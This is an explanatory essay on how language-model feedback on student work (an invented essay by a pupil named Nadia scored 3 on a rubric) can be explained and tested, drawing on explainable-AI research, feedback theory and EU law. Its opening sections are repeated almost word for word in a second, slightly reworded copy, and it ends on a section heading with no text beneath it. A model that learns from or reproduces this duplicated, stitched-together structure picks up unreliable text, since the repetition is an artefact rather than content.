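# Explaining a language model's feedback to the person whose work it judges: what counts as an explanation and how it is tested

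## What is there to explain in a language model's feedback?

People now use language models, which are programs that generate text, to comment on essays, exam answers, computer code and research papers. These comments are feedback when they are meant for the person who made the work, whether or not they include a score. That person is rarely an expert in the subject and almost never an expert in AI, so a confident remark from the model is hard for them to check. An explanation should enable them to accept the remark, dispute it or act on it.

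Explainable AI, the research field closest to this problem, developed largely around other kinds of output. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, researchers look for what inside the model led to the rejection. Feedback is unusual because it already consists of reasons, or at least of sentences that look like reasons. A student who asks for an explanation of feedback may want any of several things.

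### A short essay and a score of 3

Take an invented case. Nadia, who is fourteen, writes a paragraph on whether the school day should start later:

> Our school should start at nine instead of eight. Teenagers need more sleep than adults, and most of my class goes to bed after eleven. When I am tired I cannot follow the maths lesson. Some people say a later start is bad for parents who drive to work at eight. They are wrong. The school should start at nine.

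Her teacher marks with a rubric, a written list of criteria that often describes each score level. One line of it concerns opposing views:

| Score | Opposing views |
|---|---|
| 1 | The essay mentions no opposing view |
| 2 | The essay hints at an opposing view without stating it |
| 3 | The essay states an opposing view but gives no reason against it |
| 4 | The essay gives a reason against the opposing view |
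| 5 | The essay gives a reason and backs it with evidence |

A language model returns a score of 3 on this line, with a comment:

> You mention parents who drive to work at eight, but you only say that they are wrong. Give a reason why a later start could still work for them.

Nadia's paragraph is the *work*, and the rubric line is the *standard*. The *verdict* is the feedback's judgement of the work, here the 3 and the claim that she gives no reason against the objection. The *process* is the computation that produced the verdict. Nadia can see the work, the standard and the verdict, but not the process. The comment is a *rationale*, a text that gives reasons for a verdict. The same process produced the comment, but reading it does not let her see that process.

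### Three questions behind one "why"

Suppose Nadia asks why she got a 3. She may want to know what in her paragraph makes that score correct. She needs only the paragraph and the rubric to answer this. She can find the sentence "They are wrong", see that no reason follows it, and match that to the description of level 3. This kind of answer is a *justification*. It supports the verdict by pointing to the work and the standard, whether or not those reasons caused the verdict, so a classmate who knows nothing about the program could give it.

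She may instead be asking why the model gave her this score, perhaps because a friend got a 4 for a very similar paragraph. She can't find out by rereading the essay, because the model might give a 3 to almost everything on this criterion, mark down short paragraphs, or react to the name at the top of the page. The evidence has to come from the model, either from its scores on altered copies of the paragraph or from measurements inside it.

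Or she may want to know what to change. A good change raises the essay's score on the rubric and also improves its argument, but a change may do only the first. Adding the sentence "Studies show that parents adapt" might earn a 5 from a careless marker and persuade nobody. Because the revised paragraph doesn't exist yet, someone has to write it and judge the result to test the advice.

An explanation can answer one of these questions correctly and another wrongly. The comment on Nadia's paragraph would still be a sound justification for the 3 even if the program had based that score on the paragraph's length. If the program had instead lowered her score for the British spelling "maths", a truthful report of that would answer her question about the system, but would also show her that the verdict had no proper support.

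Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, built these questions into a tool for revising text. They took "Why?", "Why not?" and "How to?" from earlier work on explainable AI and attached them to a rubric. Clicking the level the writer received opens a "Why" explanation, and clicking a higher level opens a "Why Not". A "How To" request produces suggested edits in the writer's text, which the writer can accept or reject one by one. For Nadia, "Why not a 4?" is a sharper version of the question about her paragraph, because the answer has to name what level 4 requires and her paragraph lacks.

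The "Why" button is ambiguous. It opens a text that justifies the level by describing how the writing fits it. A user who wants to know what led the system to choose that level gets the same text and may not notice the difference. Bai and colleagues warn that a model's rationales can sound plausible and still be unfaithful to whatever determined the score.

### How the comment comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a given text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies of language models in education, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) describe predicting the next token as a language model's core objective. The probabilities come from training on very large collections of text, including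 textbooks and essays.

To get feedback, someone gives the model a prompt, the text it continues from. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reprints a typical one. It contains the task, the response to be marked, a reference answer that would score 5, and a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. Its instructions are to write detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, then a whole-number score. For Nadia, the prompt would contain the assignment, a model paragraph, her own paragraph and the descriptions of the five scores. The model would generate "You", then "mention", then "parents", and so on, finishing the comment before it generated the 3.

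The order matters. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the two possibilities in symbols. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the comment and $\hat{y}$ the score, and read $\sim$ as "drawn from the probabilities". With the comment first,

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z).$$

With the score first,

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

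If the model writes the comment first, the words about the parents can influence the score. If it gives the score first, the comment has to fit that score. Even when the comment comes first, other parts of the prompt, such as the paragraph's length or any name on it, may have influenced the 3 more than the comment did.

This procedure doesn't require the model to check its finished comment against the essay. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they may revisit a passage there, but they generate that reasoning by the same token-by-token prediction. The essay, the assignment and the rubric all influence the probabilities because they are in the prompt, and the assignment and rubric alone make certain remarks likely. "Your argument would be stronger if you dealt more fully with opposing views" suits most school essays. A model could generate it for Nadia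 from the rubric line without drawing on her paragraph.

There is evidence that this happens, most of it from models that are now old. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave an empty research paper to three automatic reviewing systems running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two detected that the paper was empty. The third praised its novel methodology and called it well written. The team also compared ratings of whole papers with ratings of only the title, abstract and introduction. On a ten-point scale, the averages were 5.34 for whole papers and 5.11 for the shortened versions with one system, 3.41 and 3.36 with another, and 5.82 and 5.76 with the last. I would not rely heavily on these averages, because an introduction summarises a paper and similar averages can hide large changes in individual ratings.

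## What is there to explain in a language model's feedback?

People now use language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to comment on essays, exam answers, computer code and research papers. These comments are feedback when they are meant for the person who made the work, with or without a score. That person is rarely an expert in the subject, and hardly ever one in AI, so a confident remark is hard for them to check. An explanation should enable them to accept the remark, dispute it or act on it.

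Explainable AI, the research field closest to this problem, developed largely around other kinds of output. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, researchers look for whatever inside the model led to the rejection. Feedback is unusual because it already consists of reasons, or at least of sentences that look like reasons. A student who asks for an explanation of it may want any of several things.

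### A short essay and a score of 3

Take an invented case. Nadia, who is fourteen, writes a paragraph on whether the school day should start later:

> Our school should start at nine instead of eight. Teenagers need more sleep than adults, and most of my class goes to bed after eleven. When I am tired I cannot follow the maths lesson. Some people say a later start is bad for parents who drive to work at eight. They are wrong. The school should start at nine.

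Her teacher marks with a rubric, a written list of criteria that often describes each score level. One line of it concerns opposing views:

| Score | Opposing views |
|---|---|
| 1 | The essay mentions no opposing view |
| 2 | The essay hints at an opposing view without stating it |
| 3 | The essay states an opposing view but gives no reason against it |
| 4 | The essay gives a reason against the opposing view |
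| 5 | The essay gives a reason and backs it with evidence |

A language model returns a score of 3 on this line, with a comment:

> You mention parents who drive to work at eight, but you only say that they are wrong. Give a reason why a later start could still work for them.

Nadia's paragraph is the *work*, and the rubric line is the *standard*. The *verdict* is the feedback's judgement of the work, here the 3 and the claim that she gives no reason against the objection. The *process* is the computation that produced the verdict. Nadia can see the first three but not the process, and the comment does not show it to her. The comment is a *rationale*, a text that gives reasons for a verdict, and the same process produced it.

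### Three questions behind one "why"

Suppose Nadia asks why she got a 3. She may want to know what in her paragraph makes that score correct. She can answer this from the paragraph and the rubric alone, and so could a classmate who knows nothing about the program. She can find the sentence "They are wrong", see that no reason follows it, and match that to the description of level 3. This kind of answer is a *justification*. It supports the verdict by pointing to the work and the standard, whether or not those reasons caused the verdict.

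She may instead be asking why the program gave her this score, perhaps because a friend got a 4 for a very similar paragraph. Rereading the essay will not answer that, because the program might give a 3 to almost everything on this criterion or mark down short paragraphs, or its scores might depend on the name at the top of the page. The evidence has to come from the program itself, either from its scores on altered copies of the paragraph or from measurements inside the model.

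She may instead want to know what to change. Because the evidence for that depends on a paragraph she hasn't written yet, someone has to try the revision and judge the result. A good change raises the essay's score on the rubric and also improves its argument, but a change can do the first without the second. For example, adding the sentence "Studies show that parents adapt" might earn a 5 from a careless marker but persuade nobody.

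A correct answer to one of these questions can accompany a wrong answer to another. The comment on Nadia's paragraph would still be a sound justification for the 3 even if the program had really based that score on the paragraph's length. If the program had instead lowered her score for the British spelling "maths", a truthful report of that would answer her question about the system, but it would also show her that the verdict had no proper support.

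*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) builds these questions into a tool for revising text. It takes "Why?", "Why not?" and "How to?" from earlier work on explainable AI and attaches them to an on-screen rubric. Writers click the level they received to see a "Why" explanation, or a higher level to see a "Why Not". A "How To" request produces suggested edits in the writer's own text, which the writer can accept or reject one by one. For Nadia, "Why not a 4?" is a more precise version of the question about her paragraph, because answering it means identifying what level 4 requires and her paragraph lacks.

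The "Why" button is ambiguous. It opens a text about how the writing fits the level, which is a justification. A user who wants to know what caused the system's output gets the same text and may not notice that it is a justification rather than a causal explanation. Bai and colleagues warn that a model's rationales can sound plausible and still be unfaithful to whatever determined the score.

### How the comment comes about

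Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, describes this prediction as a language model's core objective. The probabilities come from training on enormous collections of text, including textbooks and essays.

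To get feedback, someone puts all the material into a prompt, the text that the model continues. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reprints a typical prompt, which contains the task, the response to mark, a reference answer worth a 5, and a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. The instructions are to write detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric and then give a whole-number score. For Nadia, the prompt would contain the assignment, a reference paragraph, her own paragraph, and the descriptions of the five levels. The model would generate "You", then "mention", then "parents", and so on to the end of the comment, before generating the score of 3.

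The order matters. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the two possibilities in symbols. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the comment and $\hat{y}$ the score, and read $\sim$ as "drawn from the probabilities". With the comment first,

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z).$$

With the score first,

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

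The comment about the parents can influence the score only if the model writes the comment first. Even then, the model still has the whole prompt when it computes the score, so the 3 may depend more on the paragraph's length or any name on it than on the comment.

This procedure doesn't require the model to compare the finished comment with the essay. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may revisit a passage, but the same token-by-token prediction generates it. The essay, the assignment and the rubric all influence the probabilities because they are in the prompt, and the assignment and rubric alone make certain remarks likely. For example, "Your argument would be stronger if you dealt more fully with opposing views" suits many school essays. A model could generate it for Nadia from the rubric line without drawing on her paragraph.

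There is evidence that models comment on work they have not been given, though much of it comes from models that are now old. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave an empty research paper to three automatic reviewing systems running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of them detected that the paper was empty. The third praised its novel methodology and called it well written. The team then compared ratings of whole papers, on a ten-point scale, with ratings of the title, abstract and introduction alone. The whole papers averaged 5.34 and the shortened versions 5.11 in one system, 3.41 and 3.36 in another, and 5.82 and 5.76 in the remaining one. These averages are weaker evidence than the empty paper, because an introduction summarises the rest of the paper and similar averages can hide large changes in individual ratings.

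*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports a smaller test with a similar result. It asked a model whether one particular paper had a strong research background and addressed an important problem. The model's answers had essentially the same content whether it was given the title and abstract or the full text. However, the test covered only one paper and one question, which is a question abstracts are meant to answer. When given only the title, the model used material from the abstract of a different paper in the same batch.

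Newer models have shown a cruder version of the fault with pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images they had not provided. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, and the descriptions, read on their own, were indistinguishable from those of real images. Companies have released stronger models since, and a missing image differs from an essay that had little influence on the comment. Still, a fluent and detailed comment is poor evidence that the details came from the work, and Delikoura and colleagues warn that students mistake fluency for reliability.

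### What a look inside the model returns

If the comment cannot show Nadia the process, examining the model directly might. One family of methods gives each input token a weight. Sun writes the weights as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ estimates how important token $i$ was to the model's output. The simplest way to estimate a weight is to delete or mask the token and measure how much the output changes. In Nadia's paragraph, "wrong" might get a weight of 0.41, "parents" 0.22 and "nine" 0.03 (invented figures). Other methods search the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, for patterns that correspond to a concept.

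Researchers and developers use these methods to find faults and hidden biases in a model. The methods are also relevant to Nadia's question about the system, but Sun calls all such explanations simplified and potentially imprecise. Sun also found that token weights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of whether a model had used a text it was given.

The weights do little to answer her other two questions. A high weight on "wrong" means the score depended on that word. It might help her find the right sentence, but she can learn what is missing there only from the rubric. Deleting "wrong" may change the score even though she still hasn't answered the parents.

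Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a similar point about a program that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its users need to know what the formula does, whether it is correct and how to fix it, and an account of the model's mechanism may only confuse them. The same seems true of most students most of the time. But a student who suspects that her name lowered her mark, or a teacher deciding whether to use a feedback program with a whole year group, does need to know how the feedback is produced. They can learn a good deal about this by submitting altered copies of an essay, without examining the model's internals.

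### The properties of good feedback

Seven terms name the properties that researchers test for.

| Term | Meaning | In Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | What a comment says about the work is really there in the work | Her paragraph does mention parents who drive to work at eight |
| Specificity | The feedback fits this piece of work and would not fit others | The remark about parents would make no sense on an essay about school uniforms |
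| Sensitivity | The feedback changes when a relevant quality of the work changes | She adds a reason why parents could cope, and the score rises to 4 |
| Invariance | The feedback stays the same when only irrelevant things change | The same paragraph under the name Oliver gets a 3 and the same advice |
| Faithfulness | The stated reasons are those that in fact produced the verdict | The unanswered objection led to the 3, and the paragraph's length did not |
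| Plausibility | A rationale convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful | Nadia reads the comment and believes that it accounts for her score |
| Usefulness | The feedback helps its reader reach a goal | Her next draft answers the parents' objection |

Grounding and specificity are easy to confuse. "You argue that school should start later" is grounded but not specific, because it would fit every classmate who took that side. "You cite a survey of parents without discussing it" is specific but false, because Nadia cites no survey. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for false statements in reviews of research papers, treats such false comments as a realistic risk, based on earlier studies in which model reviewers made claims that the reviewed paper did not support.

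Sensitivity covers the content of the comments as well as the score. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) sorts comments by focus, such as praise, mistakes or requests for clarification, and tracks them from one draft stage to the next. The teacher's feedback changed significantly in five types. Feedback from the best of six language models changed in three, and feedback from some models changed in none. A teacher may shift focus because the course plan calls for it, so the number of types that change is only a rough sign of sensitivity to the writing.

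Some papers call a comment "faithful" when it matches the work, but that property is grounding. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard account of faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning, and distinguished it from plausibility. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. A rationale can be plausible even when the verdict is mistaken, as the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies the distinction to the reasoning that models write out before an answer, and warns that the orderly look of this reasoning can raise trust without justifying it.

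A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted content words more and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. Nadia could likewise write a better draft because of a comment that had no part in producing her score.

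Researchers use a few tools to test these properties. A *counterfactual edit* is a controlled change to one feature of the work, such as a new name at the top or an added reason, made to see how it affects the feedback. A *planted error* is a known mistake put into the work to see whether the feedback reports it. For example, someone might change Nadia's second sentence to "Teenagers need less sleep than adults." Because people can read only so many comments, researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates the output of a language model. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained LLM judges to rate essay feedback for specificity, helpfulness and validity. Their "helpfulness" is a rating of the comment, whereas usefulness depends on what the student manages to do with it.

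## What makes a comment an explanation for someone who is not an expert?

Three groups have worked on versions of the question of what a feedback comment should contain: social scientists who study how people explain things to each other, education researchers who study feedback, and lawyers concerned with what an institution owes a person it has judged. They agree on a good deal, including that none of them asks for a complete account, but they differ on whether an explanation has to report how the verdict was actually reached.

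### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019) surveyed research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, even though the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. Three of the survey's main findings are that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

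"Contrastive" means that a why-question usually asks why one thing happened rather than another, with the alternative left unspoken. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for both.

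When Nadia asks "Why did I get a 3?", she may mean "rather than a 4", "when my friend got a 4", or "when I got a 4 last week". The rubric is enough to explain why she got a 3 rather than a 4, but explaining why her friend got a different score may require evidence about the program.

Miller notes that a machine may find it hard to work out which foil, or alternative outcome, a person has in mind. The machine can't avoid this by reading the question as "why a 3 rather than anything else?", because Lipton showed that a full answer would have to list every cause. With a rubric, the next level up is usually a good guess. A remark such as "your opening is weak" gives the reader no such clue. Some philosophers also doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and then want the whole chain of causes.

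Once the foil is clear, an explanation can leave out most of what is true of the paragraph. In Miller's example, a program sorts pictures of small animals by their legs, wings, eyes and stingers. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". Similarly, the unsupported "They are wrong" is enough to explain the difference between a 3 and a 4 on Nadia's rubric line, and her good point about teenagers' sleep is irrelevant to that difference. This is what Miller means by "selective". People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking out one or two causes, though biases affect which ones they pick.

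Explanations are social because the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to know. A comment about a missing "rebuttal" explains nothing to a student who doesn't know the word. A teacher in the room would notice the student's confusion and rephrase the comment, but a written comment stays as it is unless the student can ask a follow-up question.

Miller's survey is about causal explanations. Applying its findings to justifications is reasonable, but the survey does not establish that they carry over. Miller also observes that explainers sometimes want to persuade, and that a system meant to win trust might do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation. That would be a bad choice for feedback, because Nadia also needs to be able to discover when a comment is wrong.

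### Feedback as information about a gap

In *The Power of Feedback*, a review of research on learning and achievement, education researchers Hattie and Timperley (2007) argued that effective feedback answers three questions: Where am I going? How am I going? Where to next? For Nadia, the goal is a paragraph that deals with an objection, her current paragraph only states one, and the next step is to add a reason. Praise of the student as a person, such as "You are a talented writer," answers none of these questions, and Hattie and Timperley found that it rarely helps.

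Sadler (1989), in *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems*, asked why students often fail to improve even when their teachers judge the work accurately. Sadler's answer was that learners need more than an accurate judgement. They have to have an idea of the standard, compare their work with it, and do something that narrows the gap. Sadler adopted a strict definition, on which information about a gap counts as feedback only when someone uses it to change the gap, so a correct comment that Nadia cannot use is not feedback.

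Sadler also wanted students to learn to make the comparison themselves, which is a reason to show it to them even when advice alone would raise the score just as much. Nadia can fix this paragraph if the comment only says "add a reason after 'They are wrong'", but seeing why the sentence falls short of the standard may also help her notice the same fault in her next essay.

However, standards are hard to put into words. Sadler thought much of what experienced teachers know about quality is tacit, and recommended using examples of work alongside written descriptions.

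None of Hattie and Timperley's questions concerns how the marker arrived at the verdict.

### What the law requires

The law does cover how the verdict came about, at least for serious decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

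The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand because the person needs it to respond to the decision and contest it. A company can't meet this requirement with a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, and the complexity of its system doesn't excuse it. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

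That last suggestion is close to Miller's contrastive explanation. Feedback differs from credit scoring in that Nadia can change her paragraph. The data behind a credit score can include a date of birth, which the customer cannot change, so the information mainly helps her contest the decision.

A lay person may be able to follow an explanation without being able to verify it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not prescribe these disclosures. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

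The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies when a decision rests on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask whoever used the system for a clear account of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those intended to evaluate learning outcomes.

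The Act's main duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published that July, delayed them. The new date for systems used in education is 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Whether the delay includes the right to an explanation is less clear. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, postpones three sections of Chapter III, but the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so it is doubtful that a student could rely on the right before those rules apply.

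The rights to an explanation in the GDPR and the AI Act apply only to decisions with serious effects, which most comments on a draft don't have. A final examination grade that decides whether someone may enter a profession could plausibly qualify, but feedback on Nadia's practice paragraph does not. The GDPR right also covers only solely automated decisions, so it doesn't apply to a mark that a teacher has really reviewed. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those whose evaluations steer a student's learning, so the maker of a feedback tool may have to test and document it even when the student has no right to an explanation.

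Examination law is closer to ordinary feedback. According to Nagl's *SoK*, an October 2026 survey of ways to grade written law exams, computer scientists usually treat a grading program as a predictor of the human grade and consider it good if it agrees with human graders. Lawyers instead treat a grade as the application of a standard to an answer. Nagl adopts the legal view, on which a grading method "must apply a stated standard and justify its result".

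Agreement with human graders is a weak basis for a grade, partly because the graders disagree so much with each other. In one German mock exam that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 people marked each script without a point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were on average 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18. Even a program that predicted the average grade perfectly would give the student no reasoning to examine or dispute.

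German examiners must give a candidate the essential reasons for the grade, but not a reason for every point. They must also respect what German law calls the candidate's answer latitude, which means they may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the expected one. The original comment on Nadia's paragraph has a small version of this problem. In the comment, she is told to give a reason why a later start could still work for the parents, but she could equally well accept that it would be hard on them and argue that pupils' sleep matters more.

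### Four conditions for a comment

Taken together, these sources suggest a working list for comments to a non-expert. None of them states it in this form.

1. The reader can find the passage that the comment is about, or the place where something is missing.
2. The reader can see the standard, in words that he or she understands.
3. The reader can see how the passage meets or misses the standard.
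4. The reader learns what change to the work would change the verdict.

Nadia's original comment only partly meets them. It leads her to the remark about parents and suggests an improvement, but she can't see the standard and doesn't know whether the improvement would affect her score. Here is a version that meets only the condition about location:

> The score for opposing views is 3. The relevant sentences are "Some people say a later start is bad for parents who drive to work at eight. They are wrong."

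She knows where to look, but might conclude that the sentences are too short or too rude, or that the program sides with the parents. Adding the standard rules those readings out:

> Your essay is at level 3 for opposing views. The sentences from "Some people say" to "They are wrong" state an opposing view but give no reason against it. An essay at level 4 gives a reason.

An adult would probably work out the rest. A fourteen-year-old may well believe that "They are wrong" is a reason, and that is the misunderstanding the comment has to deal with. So the next version connects the passage to the standard:

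> Your essay scores 3 for opposing views. A level 3 essay states an opposing view but gives no reason against it, while a level 4 essay gives a reason. From "Some people say" to "They are wrong," you state the parents' view clearly and reject it. A reader who agrees with the parents would ask why they are wrong, and you don't give a reason.

The last version adds the change:

> Your essay scores 3 for opposing views, based on the sentences from "Some people say" to "They are wrong." An essay at level 3 states an opposing view but gives no reason against it, while an essay at level 4 gives a reason. You state the parents' view clearly, and "They are wrong" shows that you reject it, but you don't explain why to a reader who agrees with them. One good reason would bring you to level 4, but rejecting their view in stronger words would leave you at 3. You could show how these parents would manage,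 or argue that pupils' sleep matters more.

The comment leaves both lines of argument open to her and also identifies a tempting change that would not work. But it is long, and comments like this on every line of a rubric would overwhelm a student, so a tool or a teacher has to choose which verdicts to explain this way.

A program can easily check that the words a comment quotes occur in the essay, and Nagl recommends doing so. But this check doesn't show whether the comment's interpretation of them is correct or whether they justify the score. Omissions are harder to locate because there are no words to quote. If a reason is missing, the comment can only point to where a reader would expect it, and someone has to read the rest of the paragraph to confirm that it isn't elsewhere.

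The standard is harder to state when nobody has written a rubric, as is common in reviews of research papers. A reviewer can still state it in a sentence, for example that a claim about a drug's effect needs a comparison with patients who did not take it. An author who thinks that standard is unreasonable can then dispute it, which is much harder with a remark like "the evidence is unconvincing".

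A comment can meet every item on the list in form and still be wrong in substance. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model marked three model-written judgments from a professional exam. The model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

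A comment may meet every condition on the list and still be unfaithful, because the list also describes a justification. An explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which the GDPR requires for serious automated decisions, also needs evidence from the system. The condition about change gives the writer a little of that evidence. "One good reason would bring you to level 4" is a prediction about the program, and she can test it by adding a good reason and resubmitting the paragraph. If the score stays at 3, either the explanation or the new score is wrong.

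### An edited copy of the student's own work

A comment can describe the change, or the tool can simply make it. Suppose Nadia gets her own paragraph back with a single clause added near the end:

> Some people say a later start is bad for parents who drive to work at eight. They are wrong, because the school could open its library at eight for pupils who arrive early. The school should start at nine.

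The edited copy is an explanation if it has a label such as "this version would get a 4". It shows her where the fault was and one way to fix it, but she still needs the rubric line to know why the clause matters.

Teachers often hand out a model essay for the same purpose, but Lipton's account of contrast suggests why an edited copy might work better. Lipton argued that a contrastive question makes sense only when the fact and the foil have similar histories, so that the differences stand out. A stranger's excellent essay differs from Nadia's in its opinion, vocabulary and structure, and she can't tell which of these differences earned it the higher score.

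McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, built a system that produces such copies. The difficulty is to raise the score on one criterion while keeping the student's own wording. Their method exploits the randomness in how a language model picks its words. The model gives each possible next token $v$ a number $\ell_v$, which is higher for likelier tokens. The program adds a random number $g_v$ to each and picks the token with the highest total:

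$$y = \arg\max_{v}\,(\ell_v + g_v).$$

If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, this is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities in the ordinary way. No model wrote the student's text, but the researchers can work backwards and draw random numbers that would have made the model produce exactly those words. They then give the model a new prompt, which asks for a higher score on one rubric line. The prompt changes the model's numbers to $\ell'_v$, and the program reuses the old random numbers:

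$$y' = \arg\max_{v}\,(\ell'_v + \beta g_v).$$

The reused numbers make the model more likely to keep the student's word when several words would do about equally well, but the model's changed preferences can outweigh those numbers when the higher score requires something new. The setting $\beta$ controls how closely the result follows the original. The researchers also trained the model on scored student writing so that it could distinguish the score levels.

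The researchers tested the system on summaries by American school pupils and on essays by university students learning English. Similarity in the table is 1 for identical texts and falls as more characters change. "Match" is the agreement between the score the researchers requested and the score an LLM judge gave the new text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

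| Method and model | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: match | Essays: similarity | Essays: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to edit as little as possible, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Gumbel Machine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Examples of each score level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With the new method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, did about as well as Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with prompting alone. Stronger models have appeared since and may need less help.

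The similarity figures are low for texts that are supposed to be light edits. A value of 0.39 means that the changes amounted to about 61% of the length of the longer text. The figures are low partly because the test included large changes in score, such as from 4 down to 1. Even so, a student who received such a rewrite would face many differences at once, as with a model essay. On the university essays, reusing the random numbers raised similarity from 0.22 to 0.48 but lowered the match with the requested score from 0.61 to 0.40.

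Four people with experience of teaching English then compared two sets of Llama's rewrites of school summaries, one from the system and one from a plain instruction to edit as little as possible. Each judged 50 pairs. They found the system's version closer to the original in 64 cases and the other version closer in 39, with 97 ties. They rated the two almost equally useful for teaching, at 2.43 and 2.46 out of 3. In 47 of the 64 cases where a teacher found the system's version closer, that teacher also preferred it for teaching. This fits the idea that closeness matters, but the same person gave both ratings, so one may have influenced the other. McNichols and colleagues did not test the rewrites with students.

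The obvious objection is that the program has done Nadia's work. She can copy the clause about the library and get her 4 without having thought of an answer to the parents. McNichols and colleagues themselves warn that students may treat the rewrite as the ideal version, lose their own voice and come to rely on imitation. Sadler's account strengthens the objection because it requires the learner to close the gap herself. Copying the clause improves Nadia's text but may not improve her ability.

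They reply that teachers should present such rewrites as illustrations rather than as corrections. That is sensible, but a finished sentence that would earn a better score is tempting to copy however someone introduces it. A tool could make copying less useful by editing a different paragraph with the same fault, or by showing the edited version only after the student has tried a revision.

It could also rewrite the work to score lower. If Nadia saw her paragraph with the parents' objection cut to "Not everyone agrees", labelled as a 2, she would learn what had earned her the 3. But she would have nothing worth copying, so she would still have to work out for herself how to reach a 4. The researchers generated lower-scoring versions for their automatic tests, but they showed the teachers only rewrites that aimed at the top score.

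## How can one check that feedback is about this piece of work?

Before judging whether the feedback on Nadia's paragraph is fair, someone has to check that the feedback describes her paragraph correctly (grounding) and would not suit other essays equally well (specificity). The checks range from a text search, which takes almost no effort, to experiments on thousands of reviews.

### Matching the quotations

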